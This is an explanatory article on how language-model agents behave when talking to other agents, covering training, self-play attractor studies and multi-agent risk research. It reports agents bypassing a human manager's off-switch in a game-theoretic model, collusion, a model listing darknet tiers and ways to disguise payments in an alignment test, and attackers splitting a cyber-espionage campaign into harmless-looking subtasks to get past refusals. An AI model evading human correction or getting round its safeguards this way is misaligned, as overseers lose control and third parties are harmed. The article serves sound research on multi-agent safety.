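# How AI agents behave when they interact with other AI agents

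## How chat models are trained, and what changes when the other party is a model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools, so it can search the web, edit a file or send an email as well as reply. Most agents are based on chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which their developers built to help one person at a time. Agents now also interact with each other. They split up programming jobs, negotiate and post on message boards, sometimes with no human reading the messages.

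Training makes a chat model tend to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and defer to its user. Developers instil and test these trained dispositions mostly in conversations with people, or with stand-ins for people. How well they carry over when another model takes the user's place is an open question.

### The stages of training

Developers first pre-train a chat model on an enormous body of documents, most of them by human writers. *The persona selection model*, an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, lists books, news articles, code and web forums among the sources. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, for a text x₁, x₂, … the procedure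 raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports using 15 trillion tokens of text for the base of its model, and then about as many more of mixed text and images.

After pre-training, a network can continue almost any document in almost any character's voice, a villain's as easily as a doctor's. Anthropic describes the next stage, post-training, as selecting one of these characters, the Assistant, and putting it centre stage.

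Developers train chat models on dialogues in a fixed format. A system prompt, which the user normally does not see, gives the assistant its instructions. The user and the assistant then alternate turns, starting with the user. A turn is one message by one party, and special markers show whose it is. Developers have the model imitate good assistant turns, then score its own attempts and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of this feedback comes from the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has Claude critique and revise its own responses against a written set of principles. The dialogues still consist of a user making requests and an assistant answering them.

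Post-training now usually includes reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job many times, an automatic check or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly graded attempts more likely. The Kimi Team sorted these tasks by ability, into categories including knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work. In a typical agentic task the model interacts with a file system, a browser or a test suite, so it gets good practice with tools but probably little practice in dealing with what others want.

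Some evidence suggests that models' tendency to take the assistant's role comes from post-training, not from the human text used in pre-training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used real conversations between people and ChatGPT to train small models to write the user's side. The models built from pre-trained networks matched real users better than those built from finished assistants. The researchers concluded that pre-trained networks are neutral and that post-training can push them towards either role.

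### Connecting two models

In an ordinary chat, user and assistant messages alternate, and post-training shapes how the model produces each assistant message from everything before it. To connect two models, a small program delivers each model's assistant message to the other as its next user message. Each model has its own copy of the transcript, in which its own messages are labeled "assistant" and its partner's "user". The two may be instances of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

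In an invented example, a researcher starts a conversation between two models without giving them a task. The researcher puts "Hello" in the first model's user slot, and the model answers, "Hello! What can I help you with today?" The program passes this to the second model as a user's message, and the second model replies, "Thanks for asking! I'm here to help too. Is there a topic you'd like to explore?" The first model receives that reply as a user's question and answers obligingly, "I'd enjoy that. Shall we talk about how language works?" Both models act as the assistant throughout, although neither has a request from a person to carry out.

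System prompts can fix some of this. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, gave one agent the role of a customer who needs a hotel room within a budget and another the role of the hotel. The agents exchanged only messages and kept separate instructions, tools, reasoning and records of the conversation. Before sending a message, an agent could make up to ten internal calls to the model, for instance to look up room prices. Either agent could use a tool to end the conversation; otherwise the program cut it off once each had replied about a dozen times. The customer's wishes do enter this exchange, but only through instructions that someone wrote beforehand, and nobody is there to revise them.

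### What a human partner supplies

The most obvious things a human user contributes are a goal and some persistence in pursuing it. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users show the same persistence. The simulated user asked a question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and proposed a different topic. Their best model built to simulate users stuck to the original question 95% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model instructed to play the user, did so 71% of the time. In another test, the assistant said it could not answer a multiple-choice question and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, again playing the user, gave an answer in about 61% of cases. Across four assistant models, the rate of slipping back into the assistant's role ranged from 20% to about 60%, even though the prompt explicitly told them to behave as users.

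People also bring new information, and they bring it untidily. They leave things out, rephrase, and think of extra requirements halfway through. In simulated coding and mathematics sessions the purpose-built user model added demands beyond its script at a rate of 43.8%, against 1.1% for GPT-4o in the same part. The assistant on the other side did worse for it: its score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. So it would be wrong to think of a person as the easy partner and a model as the hard one. On this evidence an assistant in the user's chair is, if anything, too accommodating, and that smoothness is itself unlike the conversations people have with chatbots. (The comparison is with a model of users, though a closely fitted one, and not with live users.)

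Human users may also keep an agent in its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues write that humans "ground and steer" a conversation, and that a person would normally correct a customer agent that began arguing for the hotel. This is plausible, but their experiments had no condition with human participants, so it remains an assumption.

Boredom is harder to measure, and the nearest proxy is when a user ends the conversation. Naous and colleagues scored how well each simulated user predicted the point at which the real one had left, using a 100-point measure (F1) that penalises stopping too early as well as too late. The purpose-built model scored 63.5. The assistants scored between 1 and 15, mostly because they hardly ever stopped. Real users stop early, after about two messages on average. That average is calculated from the paper's totals of 343,951 conversations and 1,047,930 training examples,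 with one example for each user message and one for the end of each conversation. Length alone therefore makes an experiment in which two models talk for thirty turns very different from these chats.

Finally, a human partner has authority. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Another company's agent is not a principal by default, but in the simplest setup its messages arrive where a user's instructions normally go. A system prompt can identify the other party, and the model's behavior then depends largely on how consistently it acts on that information.

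In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it meets in use. Naous and colleagues measured one directly by running users' opening messages, some written by people and some by assistants playing users, through a detector of machine-written text. On average, the detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written. It rated the assistants' messages between 0 and 3% likely, even though their prompts asked for brevity and the occasional typing error. Models often cope well with unfamiliar input, so such a shift does not necessarily lead to bad behaviour, but it does make a model's good behaviour with people weaker evidence than it seems of how it will behave with other models. The assistants in the study, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 models, are also much less capable than those of 2026, and the exact percentages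 may not hold for newer systems.

### Four arrangements

How much of the human contribution goes missing depends on how the agents stand to each other.

Among interactions between agents, those between an orchestrator and its subagents differ least from the chats that models are trained on. The orchestrator launches other agents, gives each one part of a job and collects the results. It looks much like a user to a subagent, because it has a goal and authority, and the work ends when the subagent returns its result. A subagent looks much like a tool to the orchestrator. These teams can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, cites Moonshot's figures of up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

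Peers on shared work have a common goal, but none of them has authority over the others. In one case from Zhang's survey, sixteen copies of Claude jointly wrote a C compiler (a program that translates the C language into machine instructions) over some 2,000 sessions. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, used a shared forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. According to the same article, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with a defined request and result, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This finding carries some weight because it is a developer's unflattering judgement of its own models.

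Agents with different owners, such as a customer's agent and a hotel's, answer to different people, who are usually absent. The two sides' interests may conflict. An agent often has instructions to withhold information that would help the other side, and its messages may be bargaining moves.

On an open platform, an agent may not even know what kind of participants it is dealing with. The best-known example is Moltbook, a message board for agents that went viral in February 2026. Agents there read posts from strangers and have no dependable way to check their models, instructions or owners. They have no common task, and their interactions have no natural end. Real systems don't always fit these categories neatly. Moonshot has previewed a feature for coordinating agents from several vendors, which would put agents with different owners into something like a single team.

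### How far training already covers other agents

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had optimised post-training for human-facing use and not for talk between agents. This was a fair description of published methods, but it was an outside view, because companies do not publish their full training data, and it is now dated.

Kimi K2.5 was a documented exception by early 2026. The Kimi Team used reinforcement learning to teach it when to launch subagents and what to hand them. But the team updated only the orchestrator, freezing the subagents and treating their output as observations from the environment, like web search results, so the training was not practice between peers. In a survey of public material up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found Kimi to be the clearest disclosed case of trained orchestration. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether they trained for coordination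 in Codex and Claude Code, their programming products that run several agents at once.

OpenAI supplied some of the missing information that August in a technical report on a security incident. It said that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a specific collaboration tool that lets a model launch a small number of subagents and exchange information with them. It added that contact by other routes fell outside the models' usual training distribution.

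The share of training that involves other agents is still unknown. OpenAI gave no figure, and Zhang judged that Moonshot had disclosed too little, including about its data, for others to reproduce its recipe. It is safest to say that interaction between agents was largely absent from the post-training of chat models up to about 2025, and that at least some frontier models of 2026 have been trained on it, mainly inside teams that a single developer set up. No comparable training with strangers' agents is on record.

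### Agents meeting in ordinary use

Agents still mostly interact with people one on one, but they have begun to deal with each other. The Indian Express, drawing on a transcript seen by The New York Times, describes a 2026 dinner in New York for 22 technology founders and investors. While they ate, 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. Dorothy Chang, the venture capital investor who organised the evening, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed agents to share only what their owners had cleared. Her agent, Margot, opened by asking each of the others to introduce itself and name one request and one offer of help.

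Chang supplied the ending and the authority manually, and Margot's opening question served as a goal. This partly worked. Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful, while others misread the prompt and asked a question instead of a favour. Rhea, an agent from the start-up CellCog, was recruiting guests for a podcast on what it is like to work with people, and said, "If your human would like you on as a guest, say so". One agent challenged the others to name a decision they could make together without their owners. Edmund Cuthbert, one of the founders present, said, "They didn't achieve anything, but it was fascinating to watch them try."

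A single evening with 14 agents and a host who set firm rules is weak evidence of how agents behave in general, and so is what happened afterwards. When CellCog's founder asked Rhea whether it had enjoyed the company of other bots, it called the chat "the best 30 minutes of my job so far". Post-training rewards answers that please the user, as this one did. The founder is now building an app where his company's agents can socialise with others.

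## Why conversation between models might shift behaviour: the theoretical accounts

There are four main explanations of why models might behave differently with each other than with people. Small biases could build up as each model responds to the other's output. There may be no human to bring the conversation back to its purpose. Copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time. And a group of agents may be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. Several could be true at once, but their predictions differ, so researchers can in principle tell them apart by experiment.

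### Amplification

Amplification starts from a bias too small to notice in any one answer. When a model's output becomes the next input, the model applies the bias again to text that already contains it. The best-known version of this account is Scott Alexander's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), which compares conversation with repeated image generation. Gene Kogan, whom Alexander credits with the discovery, gave ChatGPT a popular meme photo, asked for the same scene five seconds later, and repeated the request on each result hundreds of times. Eventually everyone in the picture was a grotesque caricature of a Black person and the rest of the scene had disappeared. The same thing happened when the request was for an exact copy. Alexander guesses that the model had a very slight tendency to make pictures more diverse. He thinks two copies of Claude drift into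 talk of spiritual bliss in the same way, "absent any grounding".

Suppose, for illustration, that a theme takes up 1% of a conversation and each turn multiplies its share by 1.2. The share reaches about 2.5% after five turns and about 95% after 25. (The factor would have to fall after that, since a share cannot exceed 100%.) Now suppose a human takes every other turn and multiplies the share by 0.8, by ignoring the theme or asking about something else. Each pair of turns then multiplies the share by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 15 pairs it has shrunk to about 0.54%. Any human factor below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, makes the theme shrink. At 0.9 it would still grow, but only to about 3% after 15 pairs.

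Chains of models show something like an attractor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through 50 model calls in a row. Each call received only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then fitted a line, final value = I + s × initial value, for properties such as toxicity and length. An s of 1 means that differences between the starting texts survive to the end, while an s of 0 means that every text ends at the same value, which is the ideal case of an attractor. Looser instructions produced stronger attraction. The texts after many steps often differed from those after one, so a test of single replies can miss the effect. The models were small or old by today's standards, and a chain, unlike a conversation, has no memory of earlier steps.

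Amplification requires errors that go in the same direction each time, so accumulated change alone does not establish it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small alterations in phrasing, meaning and fact built up when models repeatedly translated a text, but random errors could also build up this way. Arend Hintze and two colleagues found better evidence of a common direction when they connected an image generator and an image describer in a loop. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the loop converged on cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes however varied the starting prompts were. Hintze mostly attributes this to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. But Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that images that had settled after about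 100 loops sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred loops later, which steady growth of one bias would not produce.

If amplification is right, a bias measured in single replies should predict where a conversation ends up, and the bias should strengthen with each turn. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models discuss controversial topics for 20 turns. When talking to a copy of itself, each model ended in its own characteristic region of style and content, which is consistent with amplification. But when the two copies had no assigned sides, their stated opinions settled at a level typical of the model and did not become steadily more extreme. So amplification does not hold for every aspect of conversation between models, though it could still hold for tone or for particular themes.

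### The missing human signal

Another explanation doesn't require the models to start with a bias. When two models talk without a person who has a goal and persists in it, nothing corrects the conversation if it wanders. Ko and Geiping describe a version of this idea from earlier work on chatbot personas, in which the model's character, without a human partner, settles into whichever mode training reinforced most.

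People also respond to assistants with less enthusiasm than models do. *PRISM-X* (2026) scored messages from real and simulated users for sycophancy, meaning readiness to agree with and validate the assistant. Real users averaged 1.18 on a ten-point scale, with 90% getting the lowest score, while simulated users averaged 3.41. An assistant that digresses therefore gets very little encouragement from a person and somewhat more from another model.

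However, having a human in the conversation does not always prevent drift. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, attributes drift to a feedback loop between the user and the system. The user's messages constrain and correct the system, but the system also adapts to keep the user talking, and its output gradually moves away from what the user's current message asked for. A user who enjoys the digression presumably speeds this up.

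An experimenter could test the missing-signal account without bringing back a human, for instance by inserting a prewritten reminder of the task every few turns. If the lack of correction causes the drift, the reminders should stop it even between two copies of the same model. The missing-signal and amplification accounts also make different predictions about where uncorrected conversations end up. Lack of correction alone would let them drift in different directions on different runs. But when Ko and Geiping repeated some of their self-play conversations with three random seeds, the conversations ended up in similar places. So even if the absence of a human explains why the drift continues, something else must explain why its direction is consistent.

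### Copies that err together

Some group failures may happen without conversation. In a correlated failure, many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a context.

If 700 agents each have a 1% chance of making some serious error, and their errors are independent, about 7 will err, very rarely more than 15, and the chance that all of them do is 0.01⁷⁰⁰, effectively zero. If the 700 agents are instead identical, in the same context, and respond with no randomness, they all do the same thing, so there is a 1% chance that all 700 err and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of errors is 7 in both cases, so someone who tested the agents one at a time and reported the average would see no difference between the two groups.

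Real groups fall in between, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and copies rarely see exactly the same text. Even a modest correlation between agents' errors makes a large group much less predictable. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the number of errors among n agents with error rate p has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). For the 700 agents, this is about 2.6 when ρ is 0, 22 when ρ is 0.1, and 70 when ρ is 1.

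This weakens the case for making agents safe by having copies check each other. Three independent reviewers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will all miss the same one about once in a million, whereas three identical reviewers looking at identical evidence will all miss it once in a hundred. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. That should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because models from different companies learn from overlapping data and so are not fully independent either. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, surveyed eight models from six developers on topics such as human nature, truth and morality, and the models agreed on around half of the 119 positions.

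Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways many agents could go wrong together. The first is contagion, in which a bad idea spreads from agent to agent through their messages. The second is that a feature of an environment they share, such as a company's code repository, can cause each agent to go wrong separately. He thinks developers underestimate these risks, but concedes that the strength of contagion is unclear and that one team that studied it found it easy to mitigate for now.

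The simplest way to separate sameness from the other explanations is to stop the agents from exchanging messages. Contagion and amplification would both stop, but copies that face the same situation should still err together. Sameness also implies that errors should cluster by model if an experimenter replaced half of the copies with a different model.

### Safe agents, unsafe groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that a group of AI agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Agents that faithfully serve their owners can still work against each other if the owners' interests conflict. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Agents can also form a group with capabilities or goals that no single member has. The report sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate),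 conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for example in a market).

Anderson describes a misuse case in which a hacking group used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had Claude subagents carry them out. Each subagent could have done its part while still being disposed to refuse harmful requests, because none of the requests looked harmful.

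Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give a mathematical version for corrigibility, the safety property of accepting correction, which includes letting people modify the agent or switch it off. They build on an earlier model in which a single agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The agent does not know u, the action's value to the person. Acting is worth the average of u, and switching off is worth zero. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never lower than either, so the agent has good reason to wait.

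People make mistakes, though, and an agent that is confident enough in its plan expects to do better by not waiting for them. Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the person chooses. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

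Their main example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a human manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is corrigible alone: with the other switched off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. The payoffs when both are active are below, with agent 1's expected payoff first in each cell. (Switching off is never the best choice in these cases, so the table omits it.)

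| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too, and then neither gains by switching to waiting. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect far more if both waited. They don't both wait because a waiting agent leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

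This example is delicate because the beliefs, at 0.48, are just under the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. This can fail when the actions are worth more together than separately. Suppose an agent values its action at 0.4, inside the limit, and the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55, above the limit, and it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures under many other ways of combining values, but they leave those plots to a longer version.

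Their definition is also strict, because it counts a group as incorrigible if even one stable outcome has an agent bypassing the human. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets 6 for waiting and 4 for acting if the other waits, but 2 for waiting and 3 for acting if the other acts. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to act, and which outcome occurs depends on what each system expects of the other.

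These agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. Language models do not necessarily calculate payoffs in this way, and one message between them might solve the problem or make it worse. So the theorem shows that testing agents one by one cannot certify a group, but not how often real groups fail. It also suggests a way to distinguish this kind of failure from amplification or contagion, which is to remove each agent from the group and test it alone. If the failure comes only from how the agents' choices combine, each agent should still pass. If amplification or contagion has changed an agent's behaviour, that agent should fail alone too, as long as the transcript is still in its context.

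### Length or partner?

Long conversations might change models whoever is on the other side, which would explain shifts in behaviour without amplification or a missing human signal. As a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the model's context. A 200-word prompt is half of a 400-word context but only 2% of a 10,000-word one. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within a few rounds of dialogue.

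Experiments on models in conversation tend to confuse the effect of talking to another model with the effect of a long conversation, because the chats with people used for comparison are much shorter. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had copies of a model exchange 60 messages and then asked harmful questions with the conversation still in the context. Safe answers became more common in every model that had room to improve, so a shift is not always for the worse. But a dialogue about arithmetic also made attacks on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, less successful. The researchers accept that long conversation itself may account for much of the effect. They had no condition with a human partner, and neither did Ko and Geiping.

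Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the topic also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character in four areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. It moved only slightly in coding and writing, but a long way in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The partner may still matter by influencing the topic, because a person with a bug to fix keeps the conversation on the bug, while two models with no task can turn to philosophy. Ko and Geiping held length constant at 20 turns and varied the partner model. On average, two different models ended 23.6% closer together than the same two models did when each talked to a copy of itself. This is decent evidence that the partner matters, at least when all the partners are models.

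An experimenter could separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner by randomly assigning a model to talk with either a human or another model, keeping the task and opening message the same. Both kinds of conversation would run for the same number of turns, with messages of similar length. After, say, 2, 10 and 30 turns, the experimenter would give the same test to a copy of the model with the conversation so far, so that testing doesn't affect the original conversation. If length causes the change in behaviour, the two groups should change together. If the partner causes it, the groups should differ at the same turn, and if amplification occurs, that difference should grow over later turns.

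*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used a design similar to this one with human players. It paired them in a description game with another person, with GPT-5, or with GPT-5 instructed to write shorter, more humanlike descriptions. When asked what they thought their partner was, 84% of players with a human partner said human, compared with 12% of those with the ordinary GPT-5 and 59% of those with the humanlike version. An experiment on models would need a similar check, since a model might respond to what it takes its partner to be as well as to what the partner writes.

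Simulated users would be much cheaper than people, but the *PRISM-X* results make them a poor substitute. If drift were equally strong with a simulated user, that might only mean that the simulated user was too agreeable to stop it. Real people, however, normally leave after a couple of messages, so the experimenter would have to pay them to stay for thirty turns, and paid participants may tolerate a wandering conversation for longer than ordinary users would.

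## Two models left to talk freely

The simplest way to see what models do without a person is to connect two copies of one, give them no task and read what they write. Anthropic published the first systematic results in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and behaviour) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview about the results, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had already seen transcripts of similar odd behaviour "floating around the internet", though it wasn't clear what those transcripts were.

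### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". The word counts Anthropic published come from 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

Most of the conversations took the same course. The models greeted each other and said it was interesting to meet another AI. In 90–100% of conversations they soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked and praised each other at length, and their language became more poetic. By turn 30 most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or "silence" shown as blank space. The themes resembled those of Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, but the models almost never mentioned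 supernatural beings. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations settle into from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the models to behave this way.

"Consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, 96 times on average, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 199 transcripts and "dance" in 198, each more than 50 times on average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses, and five in six conversations contained none.

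Later accounts sometimes treat the stages as one. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum comment, puts the share of conversations that reach bliss at roughly 100%, and Ko and Geiping describe the whole progression as happening in more than 90%. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% is for philosophical talk about consciousness, and for the spiritual stage it wrote only "most". The Om symbol, perhaps the clearest marker of religious content, appeared in 32% of transcripts and the folded-hands emoji in 42.5%, though a conversation could easily be spiritual without either.

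When Anthropic gave the models a way to end the conversation, they used it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. This is probably the most informative result in the card, because it suggests that the conversations had run out of new content long before turn 30 and that the models wrote the blissful messages when the program made them continue.

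However, the same state also appeared when the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In Anthropic's automated tests of alignment and corrigibility, about 13% of such interactions reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns. In one of these, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, and Claude began by listing tiers of darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments. By the end it was writing about a gateless gate and a pathless path, in the manner of a Zen text. Running out of things to say is a less natural explanation here, since the auditor still had a goal.

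The card contains no matched test with people. The closest figures come from Anthropic's screening of 250,000 conversations between early users and an intermediate version of the model for expressions of distress or happiness. Anthropic flagged 1,787 for extreme happiness or joy, and 3.87% of those belonged to a cluster of excited philosophical talk about consciousness. That is about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600 of those screened. Anthropic was looking for joy rather than mysticism, and people's chats are usually much shorter than 30 turns, so this comparison surely overstates the effect of talking to another model instead of a person. It does suggest that ordinary use seldom produced anything similar.

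### The same test on later models

Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. For each model, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model, starting from variants of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It recorded each conversation's main topic and how it ended.

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations often ended |
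|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | consciousness | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | — |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | — | single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

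(Dashes and missing percentages mark results that Anthropic gives only in charts.)

The way a model's conversations end can change completely from one version to the next. Spiritual bliss disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, or more than 40 per turn, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 and Mythos Preview averaged 37. Opus 4.6, the version right after Opus 4.5, went back to trading emoji in most of its endings.

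*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary page on the Mythos Preview results, gives consciousness as the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, a figure apparently read from Anthropic's bar chart. This seems at first to contradict the earlier card, in which Anthropic reported 90–100% for the same model in 2025.

The two figures measure different things. In 2025 Anthropic counted every conversation in which the models explored consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence, however briefly. In 2026 it gave each conversation one dominant topic, so a conversation counted only if consciousness was its main subject. If two models spent six turns on whether they are conscious, ten on writing a poem together and fourteen on thanks and blessings, the conversation would count towards the 90% but probably not the 35%. The opening instructions also differed slightly. The gap between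 the figures doesn't imply that Opus 4 changed between the two tests, or that either figure is wrong.

Newer models still talk about their own minds, and their conversations have changed much more in tone and in how they end than in subject. Consciousness was the dominant topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, but "uncertainty" dominated half of them, and this was mostly uncertainty about the model's own experiences. Judging by its chart, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* puts roughly another 30% under introspection. If that reading is right, about four in five Mythos Preview conversations were still mainly about what it is like, if anything, to be the model.

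It is unclear whether the pattern has changed again since then. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a long chapter on model welfare, but its table of contents lists no section on self-interaction. The same is true of the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

There is a little evidence from outside Anthropic. For the blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a programmer linked pairs of Claude instances, using Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and opened with "Hello there." The conversations reliably fell into a small set of patterns that were hard to break out of, and the models differed from each other. The test was informal, but both findings agree with Anthropic's.

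### Goodbyes that do not end

More than half of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in a coherent discussion of why the conversation could not end. In one of Anthropic's excerpts, two copies of the model discuss whether their uncertainty about their own experience is genuine or performed, write a sonnet about it and begin to say goodbye. One promises to let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanks it and says it will let this be the last word, but a turtle emoji follows.

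The set-up explains much of this. The program prompted each model in turn until the conversation reached 30 turns, and neither model could decline to reply. They had to keep answering each other after saying goodbye, when two people would have walked away or hung up. The shortest polite reply to a farewell is another farewell, and the same is true of emojis.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview also tries to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, even on topics it appears to be engaged in. This is a minor annoyance for a person, who can ask another question or leave. But when the model talks to a copy of itself, both have this habit, so both try to end the conversation and each attempt calls for a reply.

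Some Mythos Preview conversations began with the models inventing a small task or question to work on together. According to Anthropic, this structure faded within a few turns, as the missing-signal account would predict.

Letting the models end the conversation might be an easy fix, at least for the farewells. When Opus 4 could leave, it brought the conversation to a natural conclusion and left after about seven turns. Anthropic's description of the newer test doesn't mention such an option, so it is unknown whether Mythos Preview would use one promptly.

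### Which models pull and which yield

In all of these tests, the two speakers were copies of one model. Ko and Geiping also paired different models, which makes it possible to see which model's habits prevail. They had seven models from six developers discuss 20 topics, such as tuition-free college. These discussions weren't free talk in Anthropic's sense, because in the main experiment one model supported a proposition and the other opposed it. But in self-play, each model's characteristic region appeared even when neither copy had a side to defend.

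To measure where a conversation went, Ko and Geiping converted every message into a list of 384 numbers with an embedding model, a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. They subtracted the average for each topic, so that what remained reflected the speaker more than the subject. They took a model's last message as its endpoint. Call model A's endpoint s_A when it talks to its own copy, and m_A when it talks to model B. The pull on A towards B is then

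α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

An α of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint, and an α of 1 means that A reached it. If A normally ends at 0 on a line and B at 10, and A ends at 3 after talking to B, then α is 0.3.

| Model | Average pull towards its partners (α) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 |
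| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 |

Haiku moved least toward its partners, and they generally moved further toward it than it did toward them. How much two models converged depended heavily on the pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together than in self-play, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

A judge model then scored each message from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery, agreement and rebuttal. Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, averaging 0.33 for this trait in self-play, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. Haiku also increased this trait in its partners more than any other model did. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering instead.

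The result for Haiku is fairly convincing because Anthropic found the same quirk using a different task and a different measure. In Anthropic's test, which had no topic and no assigned sides, the conversation itself was the main subject in half of Haiku 4.5's conversations. The quirk therefore probably comes from the model rather than from either experiment.

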